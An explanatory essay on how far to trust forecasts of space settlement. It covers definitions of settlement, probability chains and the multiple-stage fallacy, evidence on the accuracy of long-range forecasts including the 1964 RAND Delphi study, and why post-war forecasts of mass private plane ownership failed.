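# Forecasting What Future People Will Want and Be Able to Afford, and How Far to Trust Predictions of Space Settlement

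## What does a forecast of space settlement have to get right?

Space settlement means people living permanently and raising families off Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars or in large habitats in orbit. Engineers, company founders and governments have been forecasting it for decades, often for a particular year, but nobody has settled anywhere yet. These are long-range forecasts, which look ten or more years ahead. Such forecasts often fail because the forecaster works out what later people could build, then assumes they will want it and be able to afford it. Whether forecasts of space settlement share this weakness, and how far to trust them if they do, depends first on what they claim.

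### Visits, bases and settlements

The least demanding claim a forecast can make is that people will visit, as twelve Apollo astronauts visited the surface of the Moon. A stronger claim is that there will be a staffed base, where somebody is always on duty but nobody stays for good. In *Space settlement*, an essay for the National Space Society (NSS), an American group that campaigns for settlement, Skran (2019) compares the people at such a base to soldiers on a posting. He argues that even an International Space Station (ISS) that operated for ever would remain a base, since it has no families, births or graves. A large population does not turn a base into a settlement either. NSS's *What is a Space Settlement?* classes McMurdo Station in Antarctica, which has room for 1,250 people, as a base because it has no children and runs wholly on subsidy.

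A settlement is a place where people move permanently and raise children, even if it still depends on supplies from Earth. Families live all year at Esperanza, an Argentine base in Antarctica, mostly serving tourists. Skran calls it arguably a settlement, though not the kind that campaigners have in mind, and judges that it could not survive without large imports and a steady flow of visitors. Campaigners want a self-sustaining settlement, which would survive if people on Earth stopped supporting it.

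The definition of a settlement used here has borderline cases. A reader of Skran's essay asked about a colony of rich pensioners who have sold their homes on Earth and will never go back. It may seem odd, but this colony would not count as a settlement because its residents raise no families.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) offers a test, based on stocks, for when a supplied settlement has become self-sustaining. If imports stop, each store lasts for the usable amount divided by the yearly shortfall, and the settlement lasts only until the first indispensable item runs out. In the paper's example of 1,000 residents, with the population growing by 1% a year, replacing and adding equipment takes about 1.8 tonnes per resident per year. A self-sustaining settlement has to make all of that without essential imports and also raise a healthy next generation.

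At the start of December 2026 there was no space settlement of either kind, only two staffed bases in low Earth orbit. The seven people on the ISS had just received nearly nine tons of cargo within a week, according to NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026). Three astronauts remained on China's Tiangong after the crew change described in People's Daily's *Shenzhou-23, Shenzhou-24 astronauts complete in-orbit handover* (2026). Four astronauts had flown around the Moon that year, but nobody had landed there since Apollo, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026), and the base in that headline was still a plan.

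A forecast of space settlement has to specify the kind of settlement, because the same outcome could make it right under one definition and wrong under another. Population thresholds for a Mars colony show how much the definition matters. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), which simulates colonists with different personalities, counts a colony as stable if it keeps at least ten members, or quickly gets back to ten, over 28 years. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) gives 110 as the minimum for survival with no help from Earth. *Mars Colonization* repeats the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate of at least 5,000 for long-term survival. These numbers differ mostly because they address different questions. A colony that kept ten members for 28 years on regular deliveries would meet the first standard but provide almost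 no evidence about the population needed for long-term survival.

At the start of 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of technology predictions. He defined each event and gave a date before or after which it would happen, to discourage people from stretching the definitions, though he expected them to do so anyway. When he remarked that astronauts had reached the Moon without machine learning, some people replied that a method for tracking the spacecraft should count as machine learning.

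### Five claims in one sentence

The forecast "People will live on Mars by 2060" combines at least five claims: people can do it, somebody can pay for it, enough people want it more than the alternatives, the authorities allow it, and the settlement lasts.

Turyshev divides the question of whether people can settle space into four nested sets. The largest is what physics allows, followed by what engineers can build and keep running, what keeps a human body healthy, and what lets a population renew itself. There is less evidence about the smaller sets. Successive crews have occupied the ISS for more than 25 years, but nobody knows how pregnancy and childhood would go in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. In the mouse research Turyshev cites, 67% of Earth's gravity was the lowest level tested that preserved certain measures of muscle. He does not read that as a threshold for humans,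 and he concludes that the completion of a fully independent population "cannot yet be dated".

A forecast also has to account for money. In *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*, Donofrio and Kirk (2021) hold that Mars has all the raw materials a colony needs to sustain itself, but they regard the colony's economic viability as an open question. The usual estimates put the cost of a first mission at hundreds of billions of dollars.

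People also have to adopt the technology. Brooks observes that even if a technology works, "no-one may want to adopt it", and he gives the example of IPv6. Engineers had defined this new internet addressing system by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. There was no technical obstacle to adopting it. In 2010 the target for full adoption was 2012, but in 2014 the old system still carried 99% of traffic. Brooks admits that by his own rules of thumb, IPv6 would have been everywhere by about 2010. Moving to Mars would be a much bigger change for people than adopting a new address format.

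The need for permission can delay the use of a technology even after it works. Brooks dates the first long drive by an autonomous van on a public freeway to 1987, but thirty years later the regulations and liability rules for driverless cars were still missing. On Mars, the difficult issues would include contaminating places where native life might exist and having children in an environment that nobody has shown to be safe for them.

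Forecasters most easily forget that a settlement has to last, because its founding makes a better story than its later funding. Salotti mentions two threats, a war on Earth that destroys the launch industry and a new government that stops the programme because its cost keeps rising. A forecast depends a good deal on how a settlement's hazard rate, its chance of ending in any given year, changes with age. It also depends on what the forecaster means by lasting. Skran asks only that the founders intend permanence, and points out that Petra, in Jordan, was a real settlement although it eventually emptied.

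### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a forecaster looks at the five conditions and finds each of them likely, at 70%. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Someone who thinks every part of the story probable should then think the whole story improbable. People are bad at this. In a famous experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) describes, most people who read about an outspoken, politically active woman named Linda judged it likelier that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Two things together can never be likelier than one of them alone. Detail makes a scenario easier to picture while making it less probable, and settlement scenarios are full of detail.

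The five conditions are probably not independent, though. In general, the chance that all of them hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose there is an even chance that the coming decades bring fast growth and cheap launches. If they do, each condition has an independent 90% chance, and if they don't, each has an independent 50% chance. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.5⁵, or about 31%, nearly double what it would be if the conditions were independent. Because the conditions tend to hold together, someone who learned that four had held would put the fifth at 87%. Even with a stronger correlation, the chance of all five cannot exceed 70%, the chance of any single condition.

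Correlations can also be negative. Turyshev notes that cheaper deliveries from Earth would make living in space more viable but weaken the short-term incentive to build independent industry there. A forecast of a self-sustaining settlement has to account for both effects.

Omitting a condition makes the forecast too high, provided that the condition really is a requirement and the others do not already guarantee it. If "people can do it" covered rockets and life support but not healthy pregnancies, the forecaster needs a sixth factor. If the factors are again assumed to be independent, a 70% chance of healthy pregnancies lowers the total from 17% to 12%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 8%.

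Some people distrust this kind of multiplication, with reason. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so at most a 2% chance of passing them all. By late March, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win. Silver's method would have given only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning under uncertainty, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His first remedy, quoted in the blogger jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is to imagine, at each stage, a world in which all the earlier stages have already been passed. A candidate who has survived Iowa and New Hampshire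 is stronger than the one Silver was picturing in August.

The same method can make any project look unlikely. If a forecaster splits "people can do it" into twenty components, gives each a generous 90% chance, and treats them as independent, the product is 12%. Calculating the 17% is useful because it requires a forecaster to state which conditions she has counted and how she thinks they depend on one another, but the result is not an estimate of the chance of settling Mars.

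It also leaves open where the 70% came from. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she gives 70% happen about seven times in ten. Checking this takes a fair number of forecasts whose dates have passed, and people who forecast fifty years ahead tend to have too few. One substitute is the base rate, which is how often forecasts or events of a given kind have come true. Suppose, to invent some figures, that two out of forty old forecasts of new places to live had come true by their dates. The base rate would be 5%, and anyone who got 17% from a chain of conditions would need to explain why this case is more likely to come true than the rest. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class, the set of cases chosen for comparison.

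### Want, need and capability

Forecasters are most likely to rely on their own tastes when filling in the third of the five conditions. It helps to distinguish needs, capability and wants. A need is what people require to live and function, whatever their tastes. Capability is what a society can do with its technology and afford with its income. A want is what people would choose, given the available alternatives and their prices.

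Lunch illustrates the difference between what people need, what they are capable of getting, and what they want. An office worker needs some food at midday, and she will need about as much in thirty years. Her capability covers every lunch she could make or buy, from a homemade sandwich to a restaurant meal. She wants the lunch she picks, given the current prices and queue. If her pay doubles, her need stays the same and her capability grows. She may still bring a sandwich and use the time she saves to go home early, although a forecaster who loves restaurants will predict that she eats in one every day.

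Much of the technical writing on settlement is about need and capability. Salotti's figure of 110 settlers comes from comparing the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers can supply, which he puts at about 31% of all the hours they live. Larger groups share habitats, vehicles and machines, so the work per person falls, and at 110 people the settlers have enough hours to do it. Half of that work is raising babies, health care and other social activities. He would cut time for sport, culture and entertainment to a minimum, though not to zero. This calculation bears on whether 110 people could stay alive, but it is not evidence that people with other options would choose to live that way, or still choose it after ten years. Skran, who hopes that they will, calls the question of why anyone would bother "the vital issue". A need on Earth would not answer that question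 either, because humanity might need a refuge that hardly anyone wants to live in.

### Two meanings of "discount"

Discounting can mean two different things. A forecast discount lowers the probability assigned to an event because the prediction is about the distant future or is of a kind with a poor track record. Time discounting, which economists use, gives a benefit less weight because it comes later, even when nobody doubts that it will come.

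Turyshev's paper uses time discounting in one calculation but not in another. For a repair service in orbit that costs $100 million to set up and $2 million a year to run, he spreads the setup cost over ten years at a discount rate of 5% and gets a total of about $15 million a year. Elsewhere he estimates how much a settlement would reduce the risk of human extinction, assuming for illustration a 1% chance over a century that everyone on Earth dies. A refuge that was ready at once and had a 90% chance of working would cut the risk by 0.90 percentage points. If it took thirty years to become independent, the cut would be 0.63 points. This second calculation involves no time discounting, and the delay matters only because a refuge finished after the disaster would save nobody.

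Both operations affect expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose a settlement fifty years from now is worth 100 units and no settlement is worth nothing. If the settlement has a 17% probability, the expected value is 17 units. Someone certain of the settlement who discounts time at 5% a year would value it at about 9 units, and someone who applies both the 17% probability and the 5% rate would value it at about 1.5. Forecasters' track record can be a reason to change the 17% but not the 5%, which some people base on interest rates and others on ethics. From here on, "discount" on its own means the forecast discount, the lowering of a probability, which is the main subject of what follows.

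## How accurate have forecasts ten or more years ahead been?

A poor track record would justify lowering the probability of a settlement forecast, but few researchers have counted how many of the thousands of published long-range forecasts came true. Their counts disagree, largely because they scored forecasts in different ways. On the best evidence, accuracy declines the further ahead a forecast reaches but does not vanish, at least over the few years for which anyone has measured it well. Slowly changing totals, such as world population, have been easier to forecast than grand new projects, and forecasts of people living in space have done especially badly.

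### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of long-range forecasts in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose grants depend partly on guesses about the distant future. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises.

Vague wording often makes it hard to judge whether a forecast came true. In 1964, for example, a panel of experts expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The people who later tried to check it found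 two sources that gave different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even when the outcome is clear, the forecaster's skill may be hard to judge. Few old forecasts came with probabilities, and without them nobody can check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Scorers also usually can't tell how hard the predictions were, because hardly any of the old exercises collected a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend or a poll of educated people at the time. Many exercises also had no plan for checking the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

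These difficulties explain how one person can have two very different scores. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. A strict count of the list he cited gives 7%. On a similarly strict count, the physicist Michio Kaku scores 3% for roughly the first half of his book *Visions* (1997). That figure leaves out everything Kaku said "may" happen, since such a statement cannot turn out false, and counting those statements as successes would raise it a lot. The 3% also depends on half credit for a single prediction. Full credit would double it to 6%, so the sample can only be about 17 predictions.

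How accurate past forecasts appear depends as much on which forecasters are scored as on which predictions are. Kurzweil and Kaku both appear on Wikipedia's list of futurists, and people get onto such lists by making dramatic predictions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called the record of futurists "fine" after the consultancy Arb Research had scored the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. His judgment is compatible with the low scores for Kurzweil and Kaku because it is about different people. Forecasts of settlement by a particular year resemble Kurzweil's dated claims more than a novelist's general picture of the future, so the low scores are probably more relevant, but they are much too rough to show how much to discount such forecasts.

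### Counting forecasts by the hundred

In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues examined 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department and concluded that long-term forecasts "have a worse success rate than a random guess". Tarsney quotes that line in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophical paper on whether anyone can predictably improve the far future, among the evidence that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks.

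Five years later the same research firm reached the opposite conclusion from a different sample. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, sorted forecasts into those looking ten years ahead, eleven to twenty years, and more than twenty. All three groups were more accurate than an uninformed guess, and no group was more accurate than the others. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose its 17 documents, including *Limits to Growth*, two NASA reports, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*. One document contained only other people's forecasts. The analysts took 769 forecasts from the other 16, of which 761 were clear enough to assess. They established what had happened in 435 cases and analysed 423 after dropping 12 outliers.

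Both conclusions depend on how a random guess is defined, and there is no obvious definition for questions about timing. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If an event actually happens after ten years, any whole-number guess from 8 to 14 years passes. Someone who guesses at random from the next 20 years has a 7 in 20 chance of success, or 35%. Someone who guesses from the next 50 has a 7 in 50 chance, or 14%. A forecaster who was right a quarter of the time would do worse than the 20-year guesser and better than the 50-year guesser. Open Philanthropy does not find the random guess used in either study convincing.

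The 30% rule is also more lenient for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast passes only if the event happens within three years of the predicted date, whereas a forecast made in 1964 for 2000 would pass if the event happened any time from 1990 to 2010. This may partly explain why the longest forecasts did as well as the ten-year ones.

Some individual scores look odd too. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study treated the forecast as a claim about when employment would first reach that level, found that it had reached 55% in 1985, and marked the forecast wrong. Another forecast, about the antennas NASA would have for deep-space communication in 1985, was marked wrong by 13 years because NASA already had them in 1972. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, advises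 against drawing major conclusions from it.

Two of the study's comparisons are still useful despite that warning. Forecasts based on analysing trends did better than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy did worse than those in any other field. But forecasts based on trends can still be wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually, when the worldwide figure was about 0.3 years, and assumed that it would accelerate.

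Mullins also separates the existence of a technology from its use. The study would count a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as realised, because engineers had built some by then, but not a forecast that they would be commonplace by that year. A scorer who doesn't make this distinction will credit forecasters with predicting what people would buy when they predicted only what engineers could make.

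### Does accuracy fall to chance?

The clearest measurements come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to predict politics and economics in some sixty countries. They chose from a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. With three options, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the experts' accuracy can be compared with chance.

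Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes repeat this as if it had reached chance. His own figures, published in 2005, show a gentler decline. Besides calibration, he measured discrimination, which is how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts captured. Converted into percentages with the guide he provides, the results are roughly these:

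| Forecasters | Horizon | Average gap between probability and frequency | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in their own field | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts in their own field | mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| People outside their field | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| People outside their field | mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

At the longer horizon, the experts' probabilities were off by about one more point, and they predicted about a fifth less of the variation. Tarsney concludes that accuracy fell toward chance but stayed significantly above it, and that Tetlock may be too pessimistic about his own data. However, the table shows that over three to five years, specialists predicted no more of the variation than people outside their field, and their probabilities were slightly further off.

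In a later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at being on the right side of 50% about 375 days before a question closed. On the same questions, the best performers, known as superforecasters, did substantially better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. How far to trust a forecast therefore depends partly on who makes it, not only on how far ahead it looks.

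None of this evidence covers forecasts very far ahead. Most of the tournament's questions covered one to six months, and only a few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates by 2005. He had also collected 25-year forecasts on slow-changing matters such as national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the longer forecasts in 2023, according to an Open Philanthropy update.

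Tarsney knows of no data set on predictions more than a century ahead. He thinks a few may have succeeded, such as those of dynasty founders who may have partly foreseen how their actions would affect distant heirs, but he finds the history of such predictions more notable for its failures. Some evidence, though poor, can guide how much to discount a forecast of space settlement for 2060, but the discount for a 2200 forecast would have to be extrapolated.

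Beating chance is also a low standard. If random guessing would be right 10% of the time and a forecaster is right 20%, she is twice as accurate as chance but still wrong 80% of the time.

### What experts expected in 1964

The data-store forecast came from a survey that covered space, computing and population, so its forecasts in the three fields can be compared. Gordon and Helmer ran the survey at RAND, an American research institute (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The rest included Asimov and Clarke, according to *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016).

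The Delphi method aims to get a considered group opinion without letting the loudest person dominate. The experts never met. Each of six panels answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds, the organisers reported the spread of answers without names, asked people with unusual views for their reasons, and invited everyone to reconsider. For each development, they worked out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening, then took the median of those years.

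The organisers began by asking the science panel for inventions that were "both urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years". This question was about need and capability rather than wants, though some of the later items did mention use. For example, drugs that alter personality had to be in widespread and socially accepted use, but doctors only had to be able to correct hereditary defects.

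| Subject | Forecast in 1964 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Worldwide satellite communication by 1968 | In service by the end of the 1960s |
| Space | Permanent Moon base by 1984 | None by December 2026 |
| Space | Crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984 | None by December 2026 |
| Space | Production of rocket propellant on the Moon by 1990 | None by December 2026 |
| Space | People on Mars by 2000 | None by December 2026 |
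| Space | Military force on the Moon: never | None so far |
| Computing | Automatic translation aiding worldwide communication by 1984 | Everyday use came decades later |
| Computing | Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests by 1990 | None by 1990 |
| Computing | Newspapers reproduced in the home, after 2000 | Readers had them on home computers in the 1990s |
| Population | 4.3 billion in 1984 | About 4.8 billion |
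| Population | 5.1 billion in 2000 | About 6.1 billion |
| Population | About 8 billion in 2100 | Reached in 2022 |

The space panel predicted satellites well but human spaceflight badly. Its members agreed closely about anything due within 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that space specialists expected to keep. Such agreement is weak evidence. If fifteen experts all rely on the same official schedule, their forecasts together are little more informative than one expert's, and the schedule is no proof that governments will keep funding the program.

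The panel's median dates mean only an even chance. The survey also asked several panels for the year by which they felt 90% confident, and on average that year was 1.8 times as far ahead as the even-chance year. At that ratio, experts who gave a Moon base an even chance by 1984, twenty years ahead, would have been 90% sure of it by about 2000, so that forecast was badly wrong. The same calculation for a Mars landing gives about 2029, which is still a few years away.

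The four failed forecasts about people in space share a cause, so counting them as independent evidence would make the record look worse than it is. A country that has stopped sending crews to the Moon will not build a base there, make propellant there or go on to Mars. The conditions for a settlement similarly tend to hold or fail together.

The panels' computing forecasts erred in both directions. They were too pessimistic about when people could get a newspaper reproduced at home, which the panels between them expected decades after a permanent Moon base. They were much too optimistic about machine intelligence, where the wording of the question also affected the answers. The organisers first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, then changed the question to when there would be a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150. The median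 answer was 1995, and a quarter of the panel gave dates later than 2025. After the organisers explained that comprehending meant only being able to answer printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000, though seeing each other's answers may also have influenced the panel.

Convergence like this was normal. When a question was repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But a group can converge without getting closer to the truth. The median date for personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds, so at least two of those dates were wrong.

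The population panel's forecast of 5.1 billion people in 2000 was about 16% below the actual 6.1 billion. Its error in forecasting growth was larger, at about a third, because it expected the world to add about 2 billion people between 1963 and 2000 and the world added about 3 billion. Simply assuming growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have been more accurate, giving about 6.4 billion in 2000. But the same rate gives more than 45 billion in 2100, and the panel's forecast of 8 billion will almost certainly be much closer. The panel was right that growth would slow but expected it to happen too early.

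The panel largely agreed on when cheap, simple birth control would be available, but the spread of answers suggests that the hardest thing to predict was how far people would accept it.

The war panel was unusual in giving probabilities directly. Its median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. No such war occurred, but a well-calibrated panel would see that result nine times out of ten, so this single outcome is very little evidence of how good the panel was.

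Gordon's own review of the survey lists 13 forecasts that were on target and 5 big misses, which would be a success rate of 72%. All 13 successes come from the science panel's list of 31 developments. Only one of the 48 developments the space panel considered, the Mars landing, appears among the misses. Gordon calls his review cursory, and he gives no dates, so automatic translation counts as a success whether it came in 1984 or thirty years later. He also counts oral contraceptives, which were already on sale in the United States in 1960.

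In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) is generous in a different way. She mentions that a few nations have experimented with basic incomes when discussing a forecast of a guaranteed minimum income for the whole world, and mentions success with mice when discussing a forecast about recording information directly on the human brain. But she counts the population figures as a clear miss, by about 80 years.

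### What the successes had in common

Some of the better long-range forecasts concerned quantities that were already large and changing slowly. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. In 1980 another predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 4% too high. These forecasts could come roughly true without anyone starting anything new, because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and power stations and cars were already emitting carbon dioxide.

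Another group of successful forecasts concerned devices that someone was already developing and that were useful in small numbers, such as communication satellites and artificial organs. A third group were forecasts that something would not happen, such as the military force on the Moon. These are easy to get right because most imaginable projects never happen, but making them shows that a forecaster can tell a fashionable idea from a likely one.

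Some forecasts failed because the technology wasn't ready, not because forecasters misjudged what people wanted. Of the five big misses on Gordon's list, three were controlled fusion power, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and limited control of the weather. Many people would have liked these, but scientists and engineers could not provide them by the forecast dates. In the population forecasts, much of the uncertainty was about how many children people would choose to have. The Mars landing is harder to classify because it needed both new technology and a great deal of public money. In explaining how to run a survey of this kind, Gordon imagines an expert who expects a late landing because robots can do everything people could do there, leaving little reason to pay for a crew.

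Forecasts about space may have been less accurate than forecasts on other subjects, even when the same method produced them. Skran (2026) reviewed *Reality Check*, a book of expert forecasts from the 1990s, and found four predictions about space. He judged one conservative, one optimistic, one misinformed and on its way to being wrong, and one too dubious to include. He thought the book did much better on other subjects. Four predictions are a tiny sample, but Skran campaigns for space settlement, so he had no obvious motive to judge them harshly.

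A first space settlement has little in common with the things that were forecast accurately. It would start from nothing, unlike population or carbon dioxide, and one small settlement would not be useful in the way that one satellite is. The most similar item in the 1964 survey is the permanent Moon base, which would have been easier to achieve because it needed only ten people and no children.

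## Why did private planes and flying cars not become ordinary?

Private planes are better evidence of what people wanted than the failed Moon base, because nobody was ever offered a place there. By 1946 American companies were making thousands of private planes, the government had approved the designs, and many families could have afforded one. Forecasters were right that manufacturers could build the planes, but they badly overestimated how many people would rather buy one than use the money for something else.

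### Forecasts of a million planes

In 1930 Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher, forecast that Americans would own 250,000 private planes within ten years and a million within fifteen. According to Time magazine, he had spent six months flying 20,387 miles around the country, and he called the forecast conservative. He had earned some trust, because sixteen years earlier he had studied the car industry and correctly predicted its mergers and the failure of many carmakers.

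The full study, the Curtis Publishing Company's *The aviation industry* (1930), ran to 176 pages, but the calculation behind the million was short. *One Million Planes*, an article in the Auckland *Sun* that July, set it out. Parlin's department expected 2.75 million Americans to have incomes above £1,000 a year by 1945. It removed 40% of them as too old, too unfit or otherwise unlikely to buy, and assumed that half of the rest would buy a plane:

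2,750,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 825,000.

Sales to businesses, airlines and flying clubs would bring the total to about a million.

Most of this calculation is about capability. The forecast of what people would want is almost entirely in the final factor of 0.5, and the article gives no evidence for it. If 5% of the eligible people had bought planes instead of 50%, the answer would have been 82,500. The only support was an analogy with cars, whose numbers in America had grown from 8,000 in 1900 to 1,625,000 fifteen years later. Parlin's department was using a reference class of one product, which was one of the most successful in history.

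The Depression may partly excuse Parlin's failed forecast. American manufacturers built 5,516 civil aircraft in 1929, 2,690 in 1930 and only 803 in 1932, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1959* (1959).

World War II had given nearly 300,000 young men some pilot training, according to the American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a pamphlet for soldiers' discussion groups. Predictions of the number of private planes within five or ten years of the war ranged from 20,000 to 450,400. The highest prediction was given to the nearest hundred, even though it was more than twenty times the lowest.

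The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which licensed pilots and aircraft, made a forecast near the top of the range. It expected 400,000 registered aircraft by 1955, including 320,000 for personal and business use. *The post-war bubble* (Parks, 2013) takes this forecast from the agency's report *Civil aviation and national economy* (1945). The table compares the CAA's and Parlin's forecasts with counts from the nearest years. The 1946 count comes from Parks, and the others come from the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1957* (1957).

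| Forecast | Nearest count of all civil aircraft |
|---|---|
| Parlin, 1930: 250,000 private planes by 1940 | 26,013 at the start of 1941 |
| Parlin, 1930: 1,000,000 private planes by 1945 | About 81,000 at the end of 1946 |
| CAA, 1945: 400,000 registered aircraft by 1955 | 92,067 at the start of 1955 and 85,320 a year later |

The CAA's forecast missed by more than the figure of 92,067 aircraft suggests, because only 58,994 of them were active. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Active Air Carrier and General Aviation Fleet by Type of Aircraft* explains that American registers before 1970 also included thousands of wrecks whose owners had never asked to have them deregistered.

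Manufacturers made 33,254 personal planes in 1946, the first full year of peace, up from 1,946 the year before. But sales fell to about 15,500 in 1947 and 3,500 in 1949. Even if companies had repeated their record 1946 output every year through 1955 and nobody had scrapped a plane, the total would have been only about 380,000, less than the CAA had forecast.

### What a family could do with a plane

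The American Historical Association's pamphlet was much more sceptical than the forecasts it reported. It took a pre-war plane that cost $2,000 to buy and $1,000 a year to fly for 100 hours, and assumed that it would last seven years:

$2,000 + (7 × $1,000) = $9,000.

For that money, a driver could have bought and run three or four good cars, one after another, over the same seven years. The plane cost about $13 an hour, or 13 cents a mile at 100 miles an hour, a typical cruising speed for a cheap model.

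Even this comparison is too favourable to the plane, because its owner would also need a car. A plane could take someone from St Louis to Buffalo, but it couldn't take children to school or adults to work or the grocery store. A family would therefore have to spend the $9,000 on top of the cost of its car, and would get little for it except some long trips and the pleasure of flying.

Airlines also offered those long trips. The American Historical Association pointed out that an airliner flew two or three times as fast as a personal plane, and that someone flying alone might spend more than the airline fare. In a HistoryNet article on the craze, Joseph Bourque describes how the writer Wesley Price and a passenger flew a light plane from New York to New Orleans and back for the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1944. Bad weather delayed them, and the trip took nine days and cost nearly $500. By airline,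 the two of them could have done it in less than two days for about $300.

The cost gap remained a decade later. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a new single-engine plane cost 6.8 to 10.8 cents a mile to fly in 1956, while airline passengers paid an average of 5.3 cents a mile. A full plane could be cheaper per person, so a family with plenty of time might save money by flying itself on holiday, but most families would do this only once or twice a year.

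According to the American Historical Association, many people who bought planes before the war had already found that upkeep cost too much, that getting to and from the airport took too long, and that flying was less useful than they had expected. The average owner kept a plane for three and a half years, about half its useful life.

Income only partly explains this. A hundred owners surveyed in one part of the country earned an average of $2,200 a year. The pamphlet's $9,000, spread over seven years, would have taken well over half of that, so many of these owners presumably flew less, shared the costs or bought second-hand. They owned planes because they cared about flying. The Association likewise argued that many of those who gave up could have cut other spending if flying had mattered enough to them.

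### From plans to purchases

In March 1946, a popular magazine reported a survey that seemed to show much wider demand. About 300,000 better-off urban families listed a plane as the first or second purchase they were considering. Analysts added 100,000 rural buyers to reach 400,000, the number the CAA had forecast. The agreement impressed people at the time, but the two estimates may not have been independent.

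Sales fell far short of the stated plans. Parks gives no figure for 1948, but if it was between those for 1947 and 1949, companies sold 56,000 to 68,000 personal planes from 1946 to 1949. Many went to flying schools and businesses, but even if every one had gone to a family in the survey, fewer than a quarter of the 300,000 would have bought a new plane.

Some families may have bought surplus military planes. The Inventions of Men (2012), a history blog, reports that the government had sold about 35,000 planes of types suitable for civilian use within two years of the war. Adding all of these to the count would raise the maximum to about a third of the families, which is surely far too high.

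The survey question partly explains the gap. A family could list a plane without giving up anything else on the list, and "first or second purchase" includes people who meant to buy a car first. In a 1946 Gallup poll, a new car was what people wanted most after the war, ahead of a house and good health. Psychologists have also found that people mispredict their own behaviour, but much of the gap can be explained more simply, because the forecasters counted families who would like to own a plane as buyers.

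Orders were a much better guide. Early in 1946, 21 manufacturers had 53,000 orders. They made about 49,000 planes in 1946 and 1947 combined, and then the market collapsed. Some orders were speculative, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the companies mistook a backlog for yearly demand. Bourque's account supports this, since most buyers were enthusiasts who had been unable to get a plane earlier or had flown in the war. Once they had their planes, there was no comparable group of buyers to replace them.

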